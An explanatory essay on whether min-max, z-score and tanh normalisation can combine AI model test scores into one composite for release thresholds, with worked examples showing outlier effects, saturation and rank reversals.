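# Combining AI safety test scores: do min-max, z-score and tanh normalisation keep the comparisons that release decisions need?

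## Release decisions, test scores and the need for a common scale

AI developers test a new model before they release it. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as answering exam questions or repairing software. Others measure how it behaves when a user asks for help with a crime or an attacker tries to trick it. Each test produces a score, but the scores have different units and ranges, and a higher score is better on some tests and worse on others. *Normalisation* means converting scores from different tests to a common numerical range or unit before combining them. The combined score is called a *composite score*. A *release threshold* is a score limit that determines whether the developer may release a model or must first add stronger safeguards.

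Anthropic's September release document, *System Card* (2026), shows the kinds of test scores that might be combined. It covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that Mythos, which is for vetted users, lacks. (Anthropic upgraded both in November, with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) Without those safeguards, the model refused 85.71% of malicious tasks that involved operating a computer. An attacker with fifteen tries at hiding an instruction in the material the model reads had a 1.0% chance of success. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the model got 60.9% right without tools. A developer may also want to know how long a task a model can handle, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures in human working time. Faisal (2026),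 in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the best recent models at about one work week.

Suppose a single model had all four results and we had to decide whether to release it. Adding the raw figures would not help. If the task length of one work week is written as 40 hours, the sum is about 188 and the task length makes up a fifth of it. If it is written as 2,400 minutes, it makes up 94% of a sum of about 2,548, even though the model has not changed. Worse, the sum rises when attackers succeed more often.

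### What the tests measure

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) review 210 safety benchmarks (standard test sets) and call them normative, whereas they call capability benchmarks descriptive. For example, GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, but a reviewer may judge it worse because it can produce a weapon design and GPT-2 can't. Even so, the main or only metric in 79% of the reviewed benchmarks is the share of cases that pass or fail.

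The numbers that Anthropic published for this one model show how far the formats spread:

| Test | Result | Safer result | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 94.67% | higher | 0–100% |
| Refusals of benign requests | 0% | no effect on safety, but lower is better | 0–100% |
| Success of hidden-instruction attacks, 15 tries | 1.0% | lower | 0–100% |
| Bias on questions whose text settles the answer | −0.91% | nearest zero | −100 to 100% |
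| Virology exam | 0.58 | lower, if the worry is weapons | 0–1 |
| Simulated influence campaign | 29.5 | lower | 0–32 |
| Help to biology experts, as they rated it | 2 (median) | lower | 0–4 |
| Professional office work (GDPval-AA) | 1853 | none agreed | no ceiling |

Some scores are easy to convert so that higher is better. When Anthropic reported an attack result for an earlier model in June 2026, it had to add that the lowest figure was the best one, but subtracting an attack success rate from 100 reverses the direction. The bias score is harder to convert because the best score is zero. Claude Opus 5 scored −2.00%, Mythos 5.1 −0.91% and Claude Sonnet 5 +1.77%, so sorting from low to high puts the best of the three, Mythos 5.1, in the middle. Using the distance from zero corrects the order but discards the sign, which shows whether the errors run with a social stereotype or against it.

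Whether a high capability score is good or bad depends on the purpose of the assessment. A medical school would welcome a high virology score that would worry a biosecurity reviewer. Anthropic treats high virology scores as a warning and high protein design scores as an achievement in the same document. Anyone building a composite score has to choose a plus or minus sign for each of these tests, and that choice can't be derived from a formula.

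Tests also differ in the score that guessing would earn, which is 25% on an ordinary four-option exam and zero on a software repair task. Anthropic uses the human experts' average of 0.221 on the virology exam as its mark of expert performance, but the same score on a four-option exam would be worse than guessing. A model can reach the maximum refusal rate of 100% by refusing every request, so developers also report how often it refuses benign ones.

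A test is *saturated* when scores crowd so near its ceiling that they no longer distinguish between models. On the puzzle set ARC-AGI-1, the four models that Anthropic lists all score between 96.5% and 98.5%. In the simulated influence campaign, a variant of Mythos 5.1 with reduced training in refusal scored inside the range for the company's higher risk tier. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive, partly because the score was so near the maximum and partly because the people being persuaded were also simulated. Scores at a test's floor cause the same problem, since models that all score zero cannot be ranked. METR recently asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving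 rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) add that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

Task length avoids a fixed ceiling, at least on paper. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the *50% time horizon*, the human working time of the tasks that a model completes half the time. Researchers first time skilled people on a set of tasks. They then run the model on the same tasks and, as Epoch AI explains in *METR Time Horizons*, fit a logistic curve to its successes against the logarithm of the human time. The curve can take the form

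p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 it was around 50 minutes. In practice the measure still runs out when the task set has too few long tasks, and METR has had to add longer ones.

### Four comparisons

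What a developer needs from all these numbers is a comparison, and there are four that a release decision can turn on.

One comparison that release decisions need is between a score and a fixed limit. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on its long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other. The lower score is only 0.01 above the limit, so a conversion that shifts it slightly relative to the limit could put it below. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that developers do not always write their limits as numbers, but a release threshold on a composite score would have to be a number.

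Developers also compare a model with its predecessor, and often some test results improve while others get worse. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the fifteen-try attack success rate fell from 6.5% to 1.0%, but the harmless response rate, measured without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, worsened from 96.94% to 94.67%. Anthropic reported a similar split for Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more requests it should have accepted. A composite score resolves such cases by *compensation*, meaning that a good result on one test makes up for a bad result on another.

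The order of two models can be unreliable even on a single test. Anthropic updated its software for the virology exam and reran older models. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version but trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic does not think the shifts reflect a meaningful difference in capability, which seems right, but a rule based only on the order would have given a different result after the update.

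Comparison with other models matters because a release may or may not add to what the public can already use. METR examined Mythos 5.1 before its release and thought it likely to be more capable than the public models of the time. On the hidden-instruction attacks, Anthropic reports 9.2% for the strongest rival after fifteen tries and between 24% and 53% for most others. The conditions were not quite equal, because the Claude models ran with their standard blocking classifiers, which sometimes passed a request to an older Claude model, and Anthropic could not be sure what safeguards the rivals had. Scores on different tests are even harder to compare. Anthropic's own graded conversations use a separate marking scheme for each risk area, and the company warns that the results "should not be compared across categories".

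Finally, release decisions can depend on the size of a gap or trend. Anthropic's limit for automated AI research depends partly on whether progress has sped up dramatically, which a ranking of models cannot show. Anthropic tracks the pace with its own version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single capability scale that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks with a statistical model. Mythos 5.1 scores 161.98 on it and Mythos 5 scores 159.46, an increase that Anthropic interprets as consistent with the long-term trend.

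A gap between two safety scores can look small when measured in successes and large when measured in failures. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was 94.67%, only 1.67 percentage points below Opus 5's 96.34%. But their failure rates were 5.33% and 3.66%, so Fable 5.1 failed about 46% more often. Both descriptions are correct, and a developer who feeds the harmless response rate into a composite score has chosen the first, perhaps without noticing.

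A trend can also be more certain than the individual values it is based on. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This can happen because the doubling time doesn't change if every horizon is off by the same factor. So a method might preserve the trend and still put a model on the wrong side of a fixed limit.

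### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Which of these comparisons a score can bear depends on its type of scale.

An *ordinal* scale ranks its levels but doesn't measure the distances between them. The 0–4 rubric that experts used to rate the model's help is ordinal. Level 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time, 3 that it compares with consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 that it matches a world-leading expert. The rubric doesn't establish that the step from 3 to 4 is the same size as the step from 2 to 3. Two of the chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 at about level 3 and a third rated it 0. The average of 3, 3 and 0 is 2, a level that none of them chose. Levels are also loosely defined in benchmarks that grade the severity of harm. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason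 for where the levels lie.

An *interval* scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. The difference between 10 and 20 degrees equals the difference between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Celsius also has *anchors*, fixed points such as the freezing point of water that define the scale, so introducing a new thermometer does not change earlier readings. Yu and colleagues point out that AI safety metrics mostly lack anything like this.

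A *ratio* scale has equal steps and a true zero, so it makes sense to say "twice as much". Hours of human work are measured on a ratio scale. But a score can be a ratio scale for one quantity and not for the quantity the developer cares about. The standard time-horizon curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 human minutes, but rose more or less steadily elsewhere. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Percentages have the same weakness. Yu and colleagues note that half the toxicity score does not necessarily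 mean half the harm.

An ordinal scale is enough to check a model against a fixed limit or rank it against a predecessor or rival. Measuring the size of the gap between two models requires at least an interval scale, and claiming that one model is twice as safe as another requires a ratio scale of safety, which nobody has. Adding scores together also depends on the size of gaps, because a sum lets a gain on one test offset a loss on another.

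### A method from biometrics

Biometrics researchers faced a version of this problem two decades ago. A system that checks people by face, fingerprint and hand shape has a separate program, called a matcher, for each trait. Each matcher scores, on its own scale, how well the new sample fits the stored record.

Jain, Nandakumar and Ross (2005), in *Score normalization in multimodal biometric systems*, explain why designers usually combine evidence at the level of these scores. Combining the underlying measurements is difficult because they may be inaccessible or incompatible. Combining the matchers' yes-or-no decisions is too rigid because they contain so little information. Scores are easy to obtain and combine. The designer converts them to a common domain, merges them into one number and uses that number to accept or reject the person. In their experiments, min-max, z-score and tanh normalisation,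 each followed by a simple sum, recognised people better than the alternatives.

Combining scores has an obvious appeal for AI, because a developer also has several scores from tests that weren't designed to agree and needs to make one decision. The counterpart of using only each matcher's yes or no would be *separate limits*, a rule under which a model must satisfy a limit on every test. That rule ignores how narrowly a model passed or failed. The analogy is imperfect, because people who test a biometric system know which samples came from the genuine person and which from an impostor, so they can count each method's mistakes. Nobody has a comparable list of models that were truly safe or unsafe to release.

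Can min-max, z-score or tanh normalisation, followed by a sum, make AI test scores comparable enough for one release threshold? To do so, the composite score must still show whether a model was over a fixed limit, behind its predecessor, ahead of its rivals or well above a trend in the original scores.

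## How min-max, z-score and tanh normalisation work

A normalisation formula converts a raw score s into a normalised score n. Each formula contains a few constants, such as a minimum, maximum, mean or spread, that its user has to estimate from earlier scores. Biometrics researchers estimate them from a training set of comparisons between samples. An AI developer would estimate them from the scores of a group of models, called the *reference set*.

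*Integration of Multiple Cues in Biometric Systems* (Nandakumar, 2005), a master's thesis on the same line of experiments as *Score normalization in multimodal biometric systems*, gives the formulas for min-max, z-score and tanh normalisation. The three methods differ in what information about the scores they require and in how badly a single *outlier*, a score far from the rest of the reference set, distorts the other normalised scores.

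### Min-max and z-score normalisation

*Min-max normalisation* turns the lowest reference score into 0 and the highest into 1:

n = (s − min) / (max − min)

Min-max normalisation turns a score halfway between the minimum and maximum into 0.5. If a lower score is better, the developer can subtract the result from 1. Nandakumar considers the method best suited to scores whose limits are known in advance. If the limits are unknown, the developer has to take the minimum and maximum from the reference set, and a later model that scores above that maximum gets a normalised score above 1. Damer, Boutros and colleagues point out in *P-score* that the formula does not account for how the scores are distributed between the minimum and maximum.

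*Z-score normalisation* expresses a score as its number of standard deviations above or below the reference mean:

n = (s − μ) / σ

In the z-score formula, μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the mean. An average model gets 0 and a model two standard deviations above average gets 2. Z-scores have no fixed range, so they may run from −1 to 1 on one test and from −1 to 6 on another.

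Z-score normalisation works best for scores that follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, because a mean and a standard deviation describe that distribution completely. Subtracting one constant and dividing by another only shifts and stretches the scores, so Nandakumar can't be right to add that z-scores do not retain the shape of other distributions. Z-scores are harder to compare between tests whose distributions differ in shape, because a z-score of 2 may be rare on a test with bell-shaped scores and fairly common on a test with lopsided ones.

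Under min-max normalisation, one outlier can squeeze all the other values into a small part of the range. *Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw, 2019) lists the natural logarithms of ten people's annual incomes. Nine of them lie between 9.52 and 10.47, or roughly $14,000 to $35,000, and the tenth is 15.21, about $4 million. The nine normalised values range from 0 to 1 without the tenth income, but only from 0 to 0.17 once it is included.

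The tenth person distorts z-scores in a different way, by raising the mean from 9.97 to 10.49 and the standard deviation from 0.27 to 1.68. The z-score of the best paid of the nine falls from 1.86 to −0.01, so this person goes from far above average to very slightly below it, even though their pay hasn't changed.

The $4 million income also inflates the standard deviation it is measured against, so its z-score is only 2.8. A common rule for detecting outliers flags any score more than three standard deviations from the mean, so it misses this one. Rousseeuw calls this masking. The rule could not have flagged any income here, however large, because the largest possible z-score in a set of n scores is (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.85 for ten scores.

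### Robustness and efficiency

Some estimates are more robust than the mean and standard deviation but less efficient. Rousseeuw defines *robustness* as being less influenced by outliers and *efficiency* as being precise on clean data.

One measure of robustness is the breakdown value, the smallest share of the data that must be corrupted to move an estimate arbitrarily far. One bad score can do this to a mean, so the mean's breakdown value is close to 0% in a large set. The median, the middle score, has a breakdown value of about 50%. No sensible estimate of the centre can do better, because if most of the scores are corrupt, we can't tell which ones are the outliers.

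Efficiency measures how precise an estimate is relative to the most precise one available, usually assuming normally distributed scores. The median's efficiency is 64%, so the median of 100 scores is about as precise as the mean of 64.

A robust version of the z-score replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the *median absolute deviation*, or MAD. To find the MAD, we take each score's distance from the median and then the median of those distances. The formula is

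n = (s − median) / MAD

Among the ten incomes, the best paid of the ordinary nine gets 4.25 before the outlier arrives and 3.41 afterwards. That is a noticeable change, but the person stays well above the middle. The outlier gets 36, so it no longer hides. (These numbers are larger than z-scores partly because the MAD is smaller than the standard deviation. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes the two agree for normally distributed scores.)

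The MAD is robust, but its efficiency is only 37%. It can also scale scores badly when their distribution is not bell-shaped. In Nandakumar's data, most fingerprint scores from impostors lay close to zero, so the MAD was very small and dividing by it produced normalised scores much larger than those for faces and hands. Rousseeuw describes a better compromise called Qn, which estimates spread from the gaps between pairs of scores. It has the same 50% breakdown value as the MAD and an efficiency of 82%.

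### How Hampel's estimators treat the tails

The robust form of tanh normalisation is based on a method from the statistician Frank Hampel. The method counts ordinary scores in full and gives scores less influence the further they are from the centre, until the most extreme have none.

*A Smoothed Three-Part Redescending M-Estimator* (Martin and Clarke, 2025) sets out Hampel's function, ψ(u), which determines how strongly a score at distance u from the centre pulls on the estimate of that centre. The pull stops growing at distance a, starts to fade at b and disappears at c. Nandakumar chose these constants so that 70% of the scores lay within a of the median, 85% within b and 95% within c. The table shows the effect for scores above the centre. Scores the same distance below it pull equally hard in the opposite direction.

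| Distance from the centre | Pull, ψ(u) | Weight, ψ(u)/u | Scores affected, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to a | u | 1 | 14 |
| a to b | a | a/u | 3 |
| b to c | a(c − u)/(c − b) | a(c − u)/(u(c − b)) | 2 |
| beyond c | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The estimate of the centre is the value at which the pulls from above and below cancel out. It would be the ordinary mean if ψ(u) were equal to u at every distance. A computer can find the estimate by starting from the median, giving every score its weight from the table, calculating the weighted average, and repeating the process from that average until the result settles. The estimate of spread works similarly but uses squared distances.

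With normally distributed scores, Nandakumar's percentages put a, b and c at about 1.04, 1.44 and 1.96 standard deviations. A score 1.7 standard deviations from the centre then gets 0.30 times the weight of a score near the centre. Because the percentages are fixed in advance, about one score in twenty gets no weight, even when none of the scores is faulty. Tighter limits make the estimate more robust but less efficient. Nandakumar advises setting the limits according to how noisy the training data seem, which is a matter of judgement.

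Rousseeuw runs Tukey's bisquare on the ten incomes rather than Hampel's function, a close relative whose influence also falls to zero. The estimated centre is 9.96 with or without the $4 million income. Including that income raises the estimated spread from 0.23 to 0.29, while the standard deviation rises about sixfold. A drawback of such functions is that the pulls may cancel at more than one place, so the answer can depend on where the calculation starts.

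### Double sigmoid and tanh normalisation

For min-max, z-score and median–MAD normalisation, the graph of normalised score against raw score is a straight line. For the other two methods, it is an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle and flattens towards 0 and 1.

*Double sigmoid normalisation*, which Cappelli and colleagues used to combine fingerprint matchers, has the formula

n = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(s − t)/r))

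where t is the centre of the curve and r sets its width. The method is "double" because r can take one value, r₁, below the centre and another, r₂, above it. Nandakumar gives an example with t = 200, r₁ = 20 and r₂ = 30, on scores from 0 to 300. A raw score of 180 becomes 0.12 and a raw score of 230 becomes 0.88, so a sixth of the raw range takes up three quarters of the normalised range. A score of 300 becomes 0.999. An outlier of 3,000 would be at most about 0.001 higher, so this curve really does limit what an extreme score can do.

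The three constants are harder to estimate than a mean. Nandakumar sets t at the score that is equally likely to come from the genuine person and from an impostor. The two widths are the distances from t to the lowest genuine score and from t to the highest impostor score, after leaving out about 2% of the scores at the extreme tails so that one odd comparison doesn't set the width. This assumes that genuine and impostor scores overlap in a single region. An AI developer could not copy this method because it has no list of truly safe and unsafe models.

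*Tanh normalisation* passes a scaled-down z-score through the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1:

n = ½ (tanh(0.01z) + 1), where z = (s − μ) / σ

Tanh normalisation has two versions. Snelick and colleagues set μ and σ to the plain mean and standard deviation of all the training scores, both genuine (from comparing two samples from the same person) and impostor. Nandakumar's later version, which also appears in *Score normalization in multimodal biometric systems*, uses Hampel's estimates of the centre and spread of the genuine scores alone. Nandakumar switched to genuine scores because recognition improved, but the choice of estimator matters more for handling outliers. Snelick's version calculates μ and σ with the same formulas as an ordinary z-score, so an outlier distorts them just as much.

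Ejarque and Hernando, in *On the Effect of Score Equalization in SVM Multimodal Biometric Systems*, say the main advantage of tanh normalisation is that it suppresses outliers, whose effect "is absorbed by the compression of the extreme values". We can check how much the S-shaped curve compresses extreme values by putting some numbers into the formula and comparing the results with the straight line n = 0.5 + 0.005z, which touches the curve at its centre.

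| z | Tanh normalisation | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 3 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 55 | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| 100 | 0.881 | 1.000 |

Up to ten standard deviations from the centre, the curve and the line agree to three decimal places. Hardly any score on an ordinary test is further out than that. For practical purposes, then, tanh normalisation with the constant 0.01 is a z-score in different units, and one standard deviation is worth 0.005. (Nandakumar puts the standard deviation of the normalised genuine scores at roughly 0.01, which seems to overlook the ½ in the formula.)

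The curve has very little effect on the ten incomes. With the bisquare estimates, the $4 million income has a z of about 18, which tanh normalisation turns into 0.590 and the straight line would turn into 0.591. The robust estimates, not the curve, keep the other nine people's normalised scores apart, over a range of 0.016 compared with 0.003 for the plain mean and standard deviation. But they also push the outlier further out, to 0.590 rather than 0.514, which matters if someone adds that score to others.

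Tanh and double sigmoid normalisation use the same curve. The double sigmoid formula becomes tanh normalisation if its parameter t is the estimated centre of the scores and both widths are 100 times their estimated spread. Nandakumar fits the double sigmoid to the region where genuine and impostor scores overlap, so the curve bends among real scores. The tanh curve bends so far out that real scores almost never reach the bends.

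The constant doesn't have to be 0.01, and Ejarque and Hernando write it as k. If k is 1, the function does compress outliers as they describe. A z of 3 becomes 0.998 and a z of 4 becomes 1.000, so no outlier can get far ahead. But a model at 4 is then almost indistinguishable from a model at 3, and a safety reviewer might care a lot about that difference. Nandakumar used 0.1 for fingerprints and kept 0.01 for faces and hands because genuine fingerprint scores had a standard deviation of 202.1, against 16.7 for faces and 38.9 for hands. The larger constant preserved some of that extra spread, which amounts to manually giving fingerprints more weight.

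Near-linearity also affects where a developer could set a release threshold. A cut-off of 0.75 would be unworkable, even though it looks only moderately strict on a scale from 0 to 1, because a model would need a z of about 55 to reach it. With the plain mean and standard deviation, no model in the reference set could have a z that high unless the set contained more than 3,000 models. A workable cut-off would have to be something like 0.51, and a change in the third decimal place would matter.

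### What happens with AI test scores

Nandakumar had 100 users and, in each trial, estimated the constants from 600 sets of genuine scores and 600 sets of impostor scores. An AI developer may have only a dozen models from which to estimate them. On many safety tests, most of these models' scores are close to 100% and a few are far lower, so the distribution does not resemble a bell curve.

Suppose three models refuse 99.1%, 99.3% and 99.5% of harmful requests. Min-max normalisation converts these rates to 0, 0.5 and 1. The first model refuses nearly every request but scores 0, the same as if it had refused none. On a test with 1,000 requests, the difference between 0 and 1 would be only four requests, which could easily be chance. Z-scores are no better here, as they come out at −1, 0 and 1.

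This can also happen with real results. The harmless response rates of Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Fable 5, compared earlier, are within 2.3 percentage points of one another, but min-max normalisation would turn them into 0, 0.74 and 1.

A developer could avoid this by using the limits of the test, 0% and 100%, instead of the lowest and highest scores in the reference set. The three refusal rates would then become 0.991, 0.993 and 0.995, and neither a new model nor an outlier could change the scale. This is probably the safest form of min-max normalisation for a percentage. However, it makes the best and worst models look almost identical, even though the best fails to refuse little more than half as many requests as the worst. It also cannot be used for a test with no maximum score.

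Now add an older model that refuses only 60% of the requests, and go back to taking the constants from the reference set.

| Refusal rate | Min-max, without the older model | Min-max, with it | Z-score, with it | Median and MAD, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.1% | 0 | 0.990 | 0.49 | −0.5 |
| 99.3% | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 99.5% | 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 1.5 |
| 60.0% | not included | 0 | −1.50 | −196 |

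Min-max and z-score normalisation almost erase the differences between the three newer models. Using the median and MAD keeps them apart but gives the older model a score of −196. If we multiply the MAD by 1.4826 and use it as the spread, the older model's z is about −132. Tanh normalisation turns that into 0.066, while the straight line would give −0.16. This is one of the rare cases in which the tanh curve differs noticeably from the straight line. Robust estimates can produce z values this far from zero when scores are crowded together, although such crowding is a sign of saturation.

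Ties are a worse problem than crowding because they can make the formula divide by zero. Anthropic reports very low rates of refusing benign requests for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and its document for Opus 5 puts that model's rate among the lowest of any recent model. If more than half of the models in a reference set had a rate of exactly 0%, the median would be 0, and so would the MAD, which the formula divides by. Rousseeuw calls the collapse of a spread estimate to zero "implosion" and warns about it because spread is often in the denominator.

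Small reference sets cause problems even when the scores are normally distributed. The estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 3% with 600 scores and about 24% with ten. Small sets also cap the z-scores of the models in them, at 1.79 for a set of five. Suppose a rule required stronger safeguards for any model with a z-score above 2 on a test of dangerous capability. A model included in its own reference set of five could never trigger that rule, no matter how capable it was. Leaving the new model out of the reference set removes the cap, so a release rule would have to specify which models are in the set.

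An outlier may also result from how a test was scored. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of results for Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards pass some requests to Claude Opus 4.8. One set included Opus 4.8's answers and the other counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Suppose three other models score 60%, 70% and 80% on a biology test. Min-max normalisation gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. If Fable 5 then joins the reference set with a score of zero because its refusals count as failures, the other models' normalised scores become 0.75, 0.88 and 1, although their raw scores have not changed.

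The models in a reference set also come from different generations, and capabilities have grown so fast that normalised scores depend heavily on the unit we choose beforehand. Time horizons, for instance, have risen from about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 2,400 minutes for the best recent models. On a min-max scale between those two values, a model with a horizon of 350 minutes gets 0.13, but it gets 0.50 if we take logarithms first so that each doubling counts equally.

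Robust estimators are designed for data in which most points follow one pattern and a few outliers don't. Among AI models, an outlying score may simply belong to the newest and most capable model. Hampel's estimators would give that score little or no weight when setting the centre and spread, so a sudden jump in capability has the advantage of standing out instead of being masked by its own effect on them. But once several equally capable models have joined the reference set, the estimators give their scores more weight, the centre and spread move, and the first model's normalised score falls back towards the middle even though its abilities haven't changed.

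Even if a developer solved all these problems, equal normalised scores would not mean equal risk. Damer and colleagues criticise the classical methods, including tanh, because none of them clearly shows how a normalised score affects the accuracy of the final decision. Their own method does this by measuring how many genuine people and impostors the system would misjudge at each possible cut-off, which again requires knowing which people were genuine. Without such knowledge, a min-max score of 0.8 on both a refusal test and a virology exam means only that the model is four fifths of the way from the lowest score to the highest on each.

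## What the mathematics says the transforms preserve

Normalisation can still be useful if it keeps models in the right order and on the right side of a limit. It does both on a single test as long as the constants in the formula never change, but it may not when a developer adds up scores from several tests or includes new models in the reference set.

### One test with fixed constants

Suppose a developer estimates the minimum and maximum, or the mean and standard deviation, once and then freezes them. Min-max, z-score and tanh normalisation are then strictly increasing functions, which means that a higher raw score always gives a higher normalised score. For any two raw scores x and y and a normalisation function f,

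x > y exactly when f(x) > f(y)

so no two models can swap places. A limit L carries across in the same way. Because x ≥ L exactly when f(x) ≥ f(L), the developer can convert the limit along with the scores, and every model stays on the side it was on before.

Anthropic's limit on virology tasks was 0.80, and one model narrowly exceeded it with a score of 0.81. With an invented mean of 0.60 and standard deviation of 0.10, the limit becomes a z-score of 2.0 and the model's score becomes 2.1. Tanh normalisation turns these into 0.5100 and 0.5105, which are still in the right order, but both become 0.510 when rounded to three decimal places.

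Clipping loses information in a similar way. *WoW* (2025), which includes a benchmark for AI systems that predict how a physical scene will unfold, sets a lower and an upper anchor for each metric and treats any result beyond an anchor as equal to it. Two models above the upper anchor therefore get the same score on that metric. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer's internal scoring that also uses two reference scores but allows results below 0 and above 1, which preserves the order of models outside that range.

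*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) matches each type of scale with the transformations that preserve its meaning. Any strictly increasing function preserves the meaning of an ordinal scale, but only shifting and stretching preserve that of an interval scale. Min-max and z-score normalisation only shift and stretch, so on one test a jump that was twice as large as the previous one stays twice as large. Tanh normalisation with the usual constant of 0.01 comes very close to this. None of the three methods preserves ratios between the scores themselves. For example, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 50, min-max normalisation turns raw scores of 20 and 40 into 0.25 and 0.75, so a score that was double the other is now triple.

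These properties depend on the normalisation constants staying fixed. Suppose three models score 50, 60 and 72 on a test with a pass mark of 65. Min-max normalisation turns the pass mark into 0.68 and the middle model's 60 into 0.45, so that model fails. If a fourth model then scores 10, the 60 becomes 0.81. If the developer also reconverts the pass mark using the new minimum, it becomes 0.89 and the middle model still fails. But if the release rule still uses 0.68, the model passes.

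### Normalising sets an exchange rate between tests

With two tests, the average of a model's min-max scores is

½ (s₁ − min₁)/R₁ + ½ (s₂ − min₂)/R₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the raw scores and R₁ and R₂ are the ranges (maximum minus minimum) in the reference set. Multiplying this out gives

s₁/(2R₁) + s₂/(2R₂) − constant

The combined min-max score is a weighted sum of the raw scores plus a constant. The constant is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect their order. Each test's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its range. For z-scores, the weights are proportional to 1 divided by the standard deviation, and for median-based scaling, to 1 divided by the median absolute deviation (MAD). Tanh normalisation is so close to linear that its weights are practically those of the z-score it takes as input.

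So a developer who normalises the scores and takes a plain average still weights the tests. One point on test 1 counts as much as R₂/R₁ points on test 2. I'll call this ratio the exchange rate.

 

After normalisation, how much a point on one test counts relative to a point on another depends on how much the reference models differ on each test, not on how much each test matters. The three refusal rates in the previous section's example span only 0.4 points. If the same models span 40 points on a second test, a tenth of a point on the refusal test counts as much as ten points on the second. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices of country performance, warns that min-max normalisation can inflate the effect of indicators that lie within a small interval. It also points out that equal weighting does not mean "no weights".

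Dividing by the standard deviation gives every test the same spread, so no test dominates the ranking merely because its scores vary more. This is a sensible default for someone who wants a rough ranking and has no view on which test matters most. It is harder to defend in a safety review, because a saturated test, whose score differences are tiny and possibly random, could get the largest weight per point.

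Developers could try to correct this by giving more important tests larger weights, but Munda and Nardo (2005) show in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* why this doesn't work as intended. A weight in a weighted sum can only be a trade-off ratio, meaning the amount of one indicator that makes up for losing a unit of another. That ratio depends on the units and range of the numbers, whereas an indicator's importance does not.

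Their example is an index of three countries in which one percentage point of protected species is worth 100 million euros of GDP. If the builder divides each country's GDP by the largest, 100,000 million euros, the 100 million becomes 0.001. If the builder uses GDP per head instead, the equivalent amount is 100 euros and the largest value is 32,000, so the result is about 0.003. The weight on GDP then has to fall by a factor of about three to express the same priorities.

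### Adding a fourth model

Suppose three models, A, B and C, take two tests on which a higher score means a safer model. The developer normalises the scores on each test, averages them for each model and sets the release threshold at 0.74. Later, the developer adds a weak model, D, to the reference set.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Min-max average without D | Min-max average with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
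| A | 90 | 60 | 0.727 | 0.903 |
| B | 80 | 72 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 0 | 0.323 |
| D | 75 | 10 | not included | 0.125 |

Without D, A ranks behind B and falls short of the threshold. Adding D puts A well ahead of B and easily above the threshold, though nobody has retrained or retested A. Decision theorists call this change in order a *rank reversal*. Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues note in *The SPOTIS Rank Reversal Free Method for Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Support* that researchers recognise normalisation as a source of it.

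A and B swap places because adding D changes the exchange rate between the tests. A leads B by 10 points on test 1 and trails by 12 on test 2, so A comes out ahead whenever a point on test 1 is worth more than 1.2 points on test 2. Without D, the ranges are 20 and 22, so the exchange rate is 1.1 and B is ahead. D's score of 10 on test 2 widens that test's range to 62, which raises the exchange rate to 3.1 and puts A ahead.

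The other methods reverse the order too:

| Method | A and B without D | A and B with D | Exchange rate without D | Exchange rate with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.727, 0.750 | 0.903, 0.750 | 1.10 | 3.10 |
| Z-score | 0.470, 0.514 | 0.882, 0.520 | 1.10 | 3.15 |
| Tanh, with mean and standard deviation | 0.5023, 0.5026 | 0.5044, 0.5026 | 1.10 | 3.15 |
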